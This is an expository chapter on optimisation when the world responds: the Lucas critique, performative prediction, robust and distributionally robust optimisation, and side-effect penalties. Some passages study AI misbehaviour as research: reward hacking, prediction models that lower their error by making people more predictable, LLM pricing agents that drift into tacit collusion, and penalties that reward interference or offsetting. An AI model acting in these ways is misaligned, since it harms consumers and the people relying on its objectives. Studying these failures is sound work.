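Most optimisation models treat the surroundings as fixed while the system acts. Laufer and colleagues list feedback loops and other agents' goals and decisions among what such models neglect. In the office, the other agents are staff with fan heaters. At a heat loss of 0.5 kW per degree, the model predicts that lowering the target from 21 to 19 °C will save 1 kW. When the designers try it, somebody in a cold corner plugs in a 2 kW fan heater. The controller's own heater then has to supply 2 kW less to hold 19 °C, and its records show a saving of 3 kW. If the designers refit the model to those records, it will predict a saving of 1.5 kW per degree, three times the true figure, and the optimiser will lower the target again.

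### The Lucas critique

The first clear statement of this problem for policy models came in 1976 from the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, who credited earlier economists with much of the idea. Governments were using statistical models of the form

$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$,

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy, $e$ a random shock and $\theta$ a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how people and firms behave. Analysts compared policies by changing $x$ and leaving $\theta$ alone. Lucas objected that $\theta$ reflects decisions people made in the light of what they expected the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the decisions, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

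Lucas's example is a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Let $p$ be the probability that a credit in force this year will still exist next year, and $q$ the probability that the government will introduce one next year if there is none now. Switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment that firms want in proportion to

$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - d)$,

where $r$ is the cost of capital and $d$ the yearly rate of depreciation. Lucas used 0.14 and 0.15. If firms believe that the credit is permanent ($p = 1$, $q = 0$), the expression equals 0.29. If they expect it to last one year and return about every five years ($p = 0$, $q = 0.2$), it equals 1.31, because they hurry to buy while the credit lasts. A model that treats every credit as permanent would therefore underestimate the effect of a temporary one by a factor of 4.5. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within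 a year, and thought that a more realistic delay would probably make the factor somewhat smaller.

Forecasters kept the models accurate in the short term by re-estimating them often. This tracks changes in behaviour after they happen but does not predict the response to an untried policy, so the objection still stood. Similarly, a model that fits last winter's office logs may be wrong about how people would respond to a target of 19 °C. Some econometricians doubt that this problem is often large in real data, but designers can't assume that it is small in a system they have not yet deployed.

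Lucas concluded that outsiders can predict people's responses only if everyone understands the policy the same way. He therefore favoured evaluating fixed, announced rules over one-off decisions.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, deploy it and repeat. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, each round chooses

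$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(Z; \theta)]$,

the parameters with the lowest expected loss $\ell$ on the data that the previous model produced.

Whether this process settles depends on how strongly the data respond. Suppose that changing the parameters by some distance shifts the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ the fastest rate at which its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single point if

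$\varepsilon < \gamma / \beta$.

Each round then reduces the remaining distance to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of what it was. If $\varepsilon$ is at or above the limit, retraining can fail to settle.

An example adapted from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows both outcomes. A video site predicts how many minutes a day its users will watch a channel. Without promotion they would watch for 10 minutes, but the site promotes channels with high predictions, and each predicted minute adds $\varepsilon$ minutes of viewing. If the loss is the squared error, the best new estimate is the latest average:

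$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$.

For squared error, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

| Retrainings | Prediction with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Prediction with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 321.5 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the prediction settles at $10/(1 - 0.5) = 20$ minutes. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, each increase is a fifth larger than the one before, much as the water tank's swings grow when the gain is too high. After ten retrainings, the site predicts more than five hours a day. Viewers have limited time, so a real response must eventually weaken, but by then the site would be promoting the channel to everyone.

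*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises repeated retraining because, even when it converges, the model in use is wrong until then. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first model predicts 10 minutes, but people watch for 15.

### Stable results and good ones

A model is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it brings about itself. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. The coin carries a mark $X$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the real probability is $\tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)X$, so the prediction influences the toss. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1 - \varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu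 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a coin marked $+1$ gives these figures:

| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model has a lower average error even though its stated probability is wrong. Its exaggerated prediction pushes the coin further from an even chance, which makes the result easier to predict. A system that optimises its own accuracy can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable, which its designers probably do not want. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak.

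Neither property shows that the outcome is good for anyone. If high interest rates cause the defaults that the bank predicted, its model may be stable and perfectly accurate even though cheaper loans would have left its customers better off.

### Responses from people under assessment

People often change what a system measures in order to get a better score. Suppose a bank's risk score adds up an applicant's features $x$ with weights $\theta$, and changing the features to $x'$ costs the applicant $\lVert x' - x\rVert^2/(2\varepsilon)$. An applicant who minimises the score plus the cost chooses

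$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$.

Applicants alter a feature more when the bank gives it more weight, and $\varepsilon$ is larger when the change is easier to make. If the change were equally easy for everyone, the applicants' ranking would stay the same. But some people can change a feature more easily than others, so the score partly measures that ability. Some changes, such as paying off a debt, also reduce the real risk, and the bank should welcome them.

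This formula assumes that applicants know the weights, but applicants often guess them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI will assess them. In one study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approach tasks. Their ratings averaged 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. If an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment.

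A belief about AI caused the effect, rather than anything the assessor did. The effect reversed when Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. So a designer who knows exactly how a score works may still mispredict how people will respond to it. Publishing the rule, as Lucas recommended for economic policy, would correct such beliefs and make responses easier to predict, but applicants would also learn which features to alter.

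New technology can change how much effort it takes to respond, even when the scoring rule stays the same. Before language models, employers on Freelancer.com paid more for workers whose applications addressed the specific job, because writing one took effort. They stopped doing so after language models arrived, according to Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). In their simulation of a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

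Assessors also react. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. A system that relied on data from before that change would give the wrong weight to a good letter.

### Several optimisers at once

Other optimisers can react faster than people do. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five ways optimisers can cause one another to fail.

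| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several systems together push a variable past a limit that none would reach alone | Fishing fleets in separate regions each watch only their local catch, and the whole stock collapses |
| Coordination failure | Systems with compatible goals waste resources competing | Researchers spend so much effort on grant applications that less research gets done |
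| Adversarial optimisation | One system exploits the gaps in another's model | Traders make deals that lure others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | Somebody feeds a system false data or hides true data from it | Sellers post fake reviews |
| Goal co-option | Somebody alters a system's reward, data or output directly | An attacker changes the labels in a training set |

Testing one system at a time can miss accidental steering. Suppose ten offices in a building install the same controller, and each controller switches on 10 kW of heating at 5 a.m., when electricity is cheap. If the building's supply can carry only 80 kW, every controller will pass its own test, but the supply will fail on the first cold morning because together they draw 100 kW.

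The biologist Michael Eisen described one case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), now in the AI Incident Database. Two sellers were using programs to price an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 a day until somebody noticed. At that rate, a 100-dollar book passes 23 million dollars in just over seven weeks.

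Language-model agents can drive up prices in less obvious ways. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms selling identical goods, where the cheaper firm makes every sale. Each firm has a reason to undercut the other until the price is barely above cost. Conventional learning algorithms reached this competitive level in 25 of 28 pairings after ten million rounds.

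How language models priced depended on how the researchers set them up. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round kept prices above the competitive level when they played each other. Agents that saw summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds drove prices down almost to cost. In a related market, the researchers changed one feature at a time, and the largest effects came from hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history. They ran each variant only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

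One run shows how prices can rise without any agreement. An agent with the full history competed against a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third round, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. A tie splits the customers, so the rule made a sale every round and kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum price in round 21.

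*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes agents that quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their prompts never mentioned coordination. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it noted that lower prices can increase sales. Firms also have a reason to adopt such agents. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, the agents that saw only summaries earned 71–72% of the total profit against four conventional algorithms over 2,000 rounds. Anyone assessing a pricing agent should therefore test it against copies of itself and against likely rivals, with the same prompt and data it will have in deployment.

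### Modelling, staging and slowing down

Designers who expect a response can try to model it. Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to estimate its strength if nothing else changes in the meantime. When the video site's prediction goes from 10 to 22 and then to 36.4, it rises by 12 and then by 14.4, so the second increase is 1.2 times the first. The site can calculate this long before the prediction reaches five hours. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) suggests a simpler measure for a route planner, the share of sampled drivers who changed their route because of its predictions. In the office, a meter on the wall sockets would reveal the fan heaters.

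If the response to a policy is hard to model, designers can introduce the policy in stages. Each stage should last long enough for people to react. A single small trial is not enough, because some responses appear only at scale. Suppose the main road takes 15 minutes and a side road takes 10 when empty, plus 1.5 minutes for each tenth of the town's drivers who use it. If an app sends 5% of drivers down the side road, their journey takes under 11 minutes. At 20% it takes 13 minutes, at 50% it takes 17.5, and at 100% it takes 25. Trials at 5%, 20% and 50% would show the trend before the app sent everyone down the side road.

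Slower retraining helps when people act against the prediction. Suppose drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy, so that when an app predicts $\theta$ hundred cars an hour on a road, $22 - 1.2\,\theta$ hundred turn up. A prediction of 10 would be exactly right. If the app starts at 11 and retrains fully on each new count, it predicts 8.8, then 11.4, then 8.3, and the swings keep widening. If it moves only halfway to each new count, it predicts 9.9 and then 10.01.

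Moving halfway does not rescue the video site, where the response reinforces the prediction. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the increases grow by 10% per retraining instead of 20%, which only buys time. Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty of $\delta\theta^2$ to the loss, which changes the update to

$\theta_{t+1} = \dfrac{10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t}{1 + \delta}$.

This settles whenever $|\varepsilon| < 1 + \delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the prediction settles at 33.3 minutes, but people then watch for 50 minutes. If promotion affected all channels equally, the site could still rank them correctly, even though every prediction would be a third too low.

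## Optimising for a range of possible worlds

Checks can show that a model or an objective is wrong, but they often can't identify the right one. Robust optimisation is a way of choosing an action without knowing the right one. Designers replace the single model with an uncertainty set, a list or range of worlds that might be the real one. The optimiser then looks for the action whose worst result in the set is as good as possible.

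### How small errors ruin an optimal plan

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 linear programs from the NETLIB collection. They treated coefficients such as 8.598819 as uncertain, because these probably come from measurements or forecasts, and treated simple fractions and every number in an equation as exact. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 programs, this made the original optimal solution violate at least one constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's limit. According to *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), the violation was over 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in a program called PILOT4.

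For example, one of PILOT4's 410 constraints requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, one term is about 104,958 and the others add up to about −104,935, so the constraint only just holds. If every coefficient in the negative terms is off by 0.1% in the unfavourable direction, the sum drops by 105, or about 450% of the required 23.4. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give the error as 0.01%, but a 450% violation requires an error of 0.1%, the figure in the later book. An optimal solution normally meets the constraints that limit its score exactly, so it has no slack to absorb an error.

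### A robust program worked by hand

Suppose the office needs 60 kWh of heat before staff arrive. A heat pump turns each kWh of electricity, at 30p, into about 3 kWh of heat. A boiler turns each kWh of gas, at 10p, into 0.9 kWh of heat. With $x_1$ kWh of electricity and $x_2$ kWh of gas, the program is to

minimise $30x_1 + 10x_2$, subject to $3x_1 + 0.9x_2 \ge 60$.

The heat pump is cheaper, at 10p per kWh of heat against 11.1p, so the best plan uses 20 kWh of electricity and costs £6.00. If the pump's output is 20% lower than expected, the office gets only 48 kWh of heat instead of 60. Optimising for the average possible world gives the same plan if the pump averages 3 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity. If its output is equally likely to be above or below that average, the office gets too little heat on half of all mornings.

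To protect against any shortfall up to a fraction $\delta$, the designers replace 3 with $3(1 - \delta)$.

| Shortfall covered | Robust plan | Cost | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 kWh of electricity | £6.00 | None |
| 5% | 21.1 kWh of electricity | £6.32 | 5% |
| 10% | Either source | £6.67 | 11% |
| 20% | 66.7 kWh of gas | £6.67 | 11% |

A plain safety margin of 20% on the heat pump would use 25 kWh of electricity and cost £7.50. The robust program does better because it can switch to the boiler, whose output is known. The office pays the extra 67p every morning, even when the heat pump would have worked perfectly.

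For a general constraint $\sum_j a_j x_j \ge b$ in which each coefficient may be off by $\delta_j$, the robust version is

$\sum_j a_j x_j - \sum_j \delta_j |x_j| \ge b$.

This is still easy to solve as a linear program, but it assumes that every coefficient can be at its worst at the same time, which is often too cautious. If the office had two half-sized heat pumps with independent errors, both would rarely fall 20% short on the same morning. An ellipsoidal set leaves out such extreme combinations. If the pumps share the load evenly and the set allows either one alone to fall 20% short, the worst total shortfall is $20\%/\sqrt{2}$, or about 14%. The designers should use this set only if the errors are independent, but a cold morning would probably weaken both pumps.

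The loss in the objective from making a solution robust varies a great deal. Protecting every NETLIB program against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an antenna from 40 rings, choosing a weight for each ring to minimise the signal outside the main beam. On the scale below, the main beam should be about 1.

| Design | Stray signal, exact weights | Stray signal, weights off by up to 0.1% |
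|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 |
| Robust, every error at its worst | 0.110 | 0.110 |

On paper, the ellipsoidal design is more than three times worse than the ordinary optimum, but nobody could build the ordinary optimum accurately enough for it to work.

### Robust decisions over time

A robust Markov decision process replaces the transition probabilities with a set of them, $\mathcal{P}$. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The optimiser solves

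$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) suggests building the set from data by letting each transition probability differ from its observed frequency by some margin, which can be smaller for transitions with more observations. Penalising a learned model's uncertain predictions is a similar but looser precaution.

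One of Grand-Clément's examples has only two possible worlds. In office terms, an electrician may have wired the damper motor backwards, so the command that opens it could be A or B. At every second step the controller picks a command, and it earns a reward of 1 at the next step if the damper opens. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that uses only the current state tosses a coin each time and guarantees a total discounted reward of 2.37. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, then use the result to choose the right command from then on. That guarantees 4.29, close to the 4.74 possible if the controller is given the correct wiring from the start. The best robust policy may therefore have to experiment, and ruling out memory can lose much of the guaranteed reward.

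For general sets, even calculating the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every problem, and designers usually simplify the set. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the strictest common version as protection against an adversary who chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. For the damper, that adversary could make both commands fail, which would reduce the guaranteed value to zero even though one of the commands always works. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, object more generally that treating states separately can be very conservative when their transitions depend on common causes, as they do in many applications.

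### Sets of probability distributions

Robust optimisation doesn't consider how likely each world is. Distributionally robust optimisation uses probabilities but allows for errors in them. It chooses the decision with the best worst-case expected result across a set of probability distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

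A designer can use the same information to choose the size of a heater. Suppose the heat needed on January mornings averages 8 kW with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and the heater is allowed to be too small on at most 5% of those mornings.

| Assumption about the heat needed | Heater size |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 9.6 kW |
| Any distribution with this mean and standard deviation | 12.4 kW |
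| Any value up to a physical maximum of 15 kW | 15 kW |

The middle row follows from Cantelli's inequality, which says that a quantity lies at least $k$ standard deviations above its mean with probability at most $1/(1+k^2)$. Setting this bound to 5% gives $k = 4.36$. In the distribution that reaches the bound, the required power is 7.8 kW on 95% of mornings and 12.4 kW on the rest, which is unlike any real winter. Kuhn and colleagues identify this as the weakness of sets defined by means and variances, which contain implausible distributions that plentiful data could rule out.

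Many newer methods instead include every distribution within a certain distance of the recorded data. A popular choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If an error of 1 kW can change the cost by at most 30p, a set with a radius of 0.5 kW adds at most 15p to the expected cost. Designers can shrink the radius as they collect more data.

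### Treating the objective as uncertain

Designers can also be unsure what they want the system to do. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The method assumes that designers chose their wording because it produced good behaviour in the settings where they tested it. If $w$ is the intended reward and $\tilde w$ the stated one, the probability of stating $\tilde w$ is proportional to

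$\exp\big(\beta \times \text{score under } w \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in the tests}\big)$,

where $\beta$ measures how carefully the designers chose. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intention, and the system can plan cautiously across those that remain plausible.

Suppose the office's designers could have written a reward with or without a term for fresh air, and wrote the one without. The system starts with a 50% probability that they care about fresh air. If they tested the controller in May, when it opens the damper anyway to cool the rooms, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour. Their choice of reward is then no evidence of whether they care, so the probability stays at 50%, and a cautious system would keep the damper open in January. If they tested in January, and the wrong wording would have lowered the score by 3 points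 with $\beta = 1$, the probability falls to $1/(1 + e^3)$, or about 5%.

The January conclusion is sound only if the designers would have noticed the stale air. In a two-hour trial, most of the rise in carbon dioxide would have come after the trial ended, and the method would wrongly treat the designers as not caring about stale air when they didn't know about it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that the approach assumes the stated reward already leads to near-optimal behaviour, which was untrue in their own test problems. The method also works only if fresh air is on its list of things designers might care about.

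Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead use people's preferences to correct the stated reward. Their method trains a policy on that reward, shows people its runs beside those of an existing policy, and asks which they prefer. It then learns a correction from the answers and repeats the process. The method changes the reward as little as possible where it already matches people's preferences, and otherwise favours lowering the reward for the worse run, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. On a set of reward-hacking problems, this matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. A statistical model supplied the preferences in these experiments, so they don't test whether real people would notice reward hacking.

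### Training against every correlated reward

Liu and colleagues apply the worst-case principle to the reward. They start from a reference policy, such as the office's old heating schedule, and assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ over the situations this policy visits. Training then maximises the return under the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let $D$ be the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the old one's. The guaranteed gain in true reward is

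$rG - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2 - G^2}$.

For a change in behaviour of size $D$, the proxy gain $G$ can be at most $D$. The formula gives a positive guarantee only if $G$ exceeds $\sqrt{1 - r^2}\,D$. With a correlation of 0.9, the policy needs 44% of the largest possible proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.4, it needs 92%, so almost any change made for another reason removes the guarantee. A policy with $G = 1$ and $D = 2$ has a guaranteed gain of 0.14 standard deviations when $r$ is 0.9, but could lose 1.19 when $r$ is 0.4.

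Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control, a simulated tomato garden and a language model, with five training runs in each. For the language model, a network with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. They mainly compared the method with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the single proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy. The new method achieved better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward.

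The new method trains for worst-case return, so this result partly follows from its design. A fairer test scored the finished traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the other two.

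The guarantee also covers only situations that the reference policy visits. Some trained policies reached other situations. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case scores and separately reported what share of runs they made up.

### The set is another closed world

A second version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and acceleration. It gave the best worst-case results across rewards of that kind. Its performance declined when the scoring included features that were missing from training, even though the method allowed for a range of weights on the known ones.

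All the methods in this family protect only against the possibilities they include. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the real data lie inside the chosen set. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight when several value estimates or human raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulations with three artificial raters. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, so it doesn't protect against something all the raters overlook.

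Protecting a plan against the uncertainties its designers listed can worsen a variable they omitted. Suppose a controller supplies 200 L/s of fresh air whenever its 15 kW heater can still hold the room at 21 °C. When it is 20 degrees colder outdoors, the walls lose 10 kW and warming the fresh air takes 4.8 kW, which is just within the heater's capacity. If the designers make the plan robust to walls that lose up to 12 kW, only 3 kW is left for fresh air. To protect the temperature, the controller cuts the supply to 125 L/s, and the steady-state rise in carbon dioxide, the omitted variable, goes from 500 to 800 ppm.

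Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that this pattern is common in engineering and biology. Systems tuned for high performance, by design or evolution, withstand the shocks they were tuned to handle but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of internet servers, which cope well with swings in traffic but badly with software bugs.

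Carlson and Doyle's standard illustration is a forest that needs firebreaks. In a simple version, two 100-hectare forests share enough firebreaks for 20 compartments, and each fire burns one compartment. Lightning starts 90% of fires in the first forest. If the first forest is divided into $n_1$ equal compartments and the second into $n_2$, the average fire burns $90/n_1 + 10/n_2$ hectares. This is smallest when $n_1 : n_2$ is $\sqrt{90} : \sqrt{10}$, or 3 to 1.

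| Compartments in each forest | Average fire, as expected | Average fire if the lightning pattern reverses | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 | 8.0 hectares | 18.7 hectares | 20 hectares |
| 12 and 8 | 8.8 hectares | 12.1 hectares | 12.5 hectares |
| 10 and 10 | 10 hectares | 10 hectares | 10 hectares |

The best design for the expected lightning is the worst one if the pattern reverses, because its extra firebreaks came from the second forest. The design in the middle row makes the average fire 9% larger. It resembles the remedy in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, where Newman, Girvan and Farmer add an aversion to large losses to the same kind of model. They found that this makes disastrous events far less frequent, even when the designer has made no mistakes.

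Carlson and Doyle also claimed that such tuning explains why the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow power laws. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that their derivation already assumes other power laws. The fragility argument doesn't depend on their claim about power laws, but it does depend on robustness using up something scarce, like the firebreaks. Where robustness uses up very little, as in the NETLIB programs, there is much less reason to expect new weaknesses. None of the three designs would help against burning embers that blow across a firebreak, because the model has no wind.

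### Choosing the set

Designers should start from evidence about how large each error can be, such as a sensor's accuracy or the spread of past forecast errors. For a set of distributions, statistical theory can supply a radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with high probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that such radii can be too conservative, and lists resampling and validation on separate data as more adaptive alternatives. Conformal prediction, which sets a range from past prediction errors, gives a sensible starting value, but *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that this value does not generally guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

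If there is little evidence, designers can set a budget and find the largest set they can cover within it. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) recommends this for one class of problems, where it was easier to compute than minimising the risk of failure and slightly more robust on new data. In the heating example, a budget of £6.30 covers a heat pump shortfall of up to 4.8%. Another 37p covers any shortfall, because the plan then uses only the boiler. Calculating the cost for several set sizes shows where a small increase in budget would cover a much larger set.

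**A result worse than the guaranteed worst case means that the set is too small or that the model around it is wrong.** Designers can look for such results in old records before the system goes live. If none of 100 past mornings falls outside the set, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar mornings will. They should also double every range and recalculate the result without changing the plan. The heating plan that covers a 5% shortfall would deliver about 5% too little heat if the shortfall were 10%, which staff would barely notice. If a plan fails completely just outside its set, it needs a larger set.

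If the set of possible worlds is too large, the plans will be too cautious. The optimiser may find no acceptable action, or never depart from the reference policy. Designers should show the worst world the optimiser found to somebody who knows the real setting. If an engineer says the two damper commands can't fail together, the designers should remove that combination before they narrow any individual range.

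None of these signs would appear for a variable outside the set, so the robust plan needs to be checked against the inventory like any other plan.

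## Limiting side effects and the strength of optimisation

Designers can guard against side effects without naming the variables at risk, either by penalising a system for changing the world more than its task requires or by limiting how hard it searches for a high score. Both approaches assume that the present state of the world is mostly acceptable and that serious harm usually comes from large or unusual changes.

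### Penalties for lost options

A side-effect penalty compares the state of the world, $s_t$, with a baseline state $s'_t$. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system a total reward of

$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$,

where $d$ measures the deviation from the baseline and $\beta$ sets its weight. A simple choice of $d$ is whether the system could still get back to the baseline. But that gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking a hundred.

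Relative reachability measures how many options an action removes. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$R(x; y) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$,

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \dfrac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$.

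Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each whole or broken, so there are 40 possible states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking one vase leaves 20 states reachable and gives a penalty of 0.5, while breaking both leaves 10 and gives a penalty of 0.75. With more vases, the penalty for breaking $k$ of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the tenth adds only 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but this requires someone to specify the weights.

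Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces the states with a set of auxiliary rewards. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the system could still earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and let $a_0$ be doing nothing. In the form that Overman and Bayati (2026) give in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the system maximises

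$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\dfrac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$.

If three auxiliary rewards are worth 10, 8 and 6 after doing nothing, and 4, 8 and 7 after some action, the penalty is $7\lambda/24$, because the loss of 6 and the gain of 1 both count as changes. The idea is that an action that changes what is achievable for many arbitrary goals probably also affects goals that people care about. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly chosen auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in simple environments.

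However, the system calculates these penalties inside its model, so they can protect a variable missing from the objective only if the model includes it. The ventilation controller's states record temperature but not carbon dioxide, so closing the damper makes no state unreachable and incurs no penalty. If the designers add carbon dioxide to the states, relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$ still gives no penalty, because opening the damper clears the air again. A discount of 0.99 per minute does give one. With 200 L/s of fresh air, carbon dioxide takes nearly four hours to fall from 5,000 ppm above its usual level to within 50 ppm of it, so the reachability of fresh air drops to about 0.1.

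### How a baseline can reward bad behaviour

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the world with | Behaviour it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system began | Interference: taking sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the system had never acted | Offsetting: rescuing a vase from the belt for a reward, then putting it back to break |
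| Stepwise inaction | The world if the system had skipped only its latest action | Accepting any harm that doing nothing would also cause |

They scored each agent from 0 for unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour, averaged over 20 runs. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalised using either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 in the sushi world. With the inaction baseline, the agent penalised using discounted relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world. In both cases, a badly designed penalty caused harm that an agent without one mostly avoided. Penalties helped in a third world, where the shortest route meant pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The agent without a penalty scored 0 there, while agents using either measure scored close to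 1 with every baseline.

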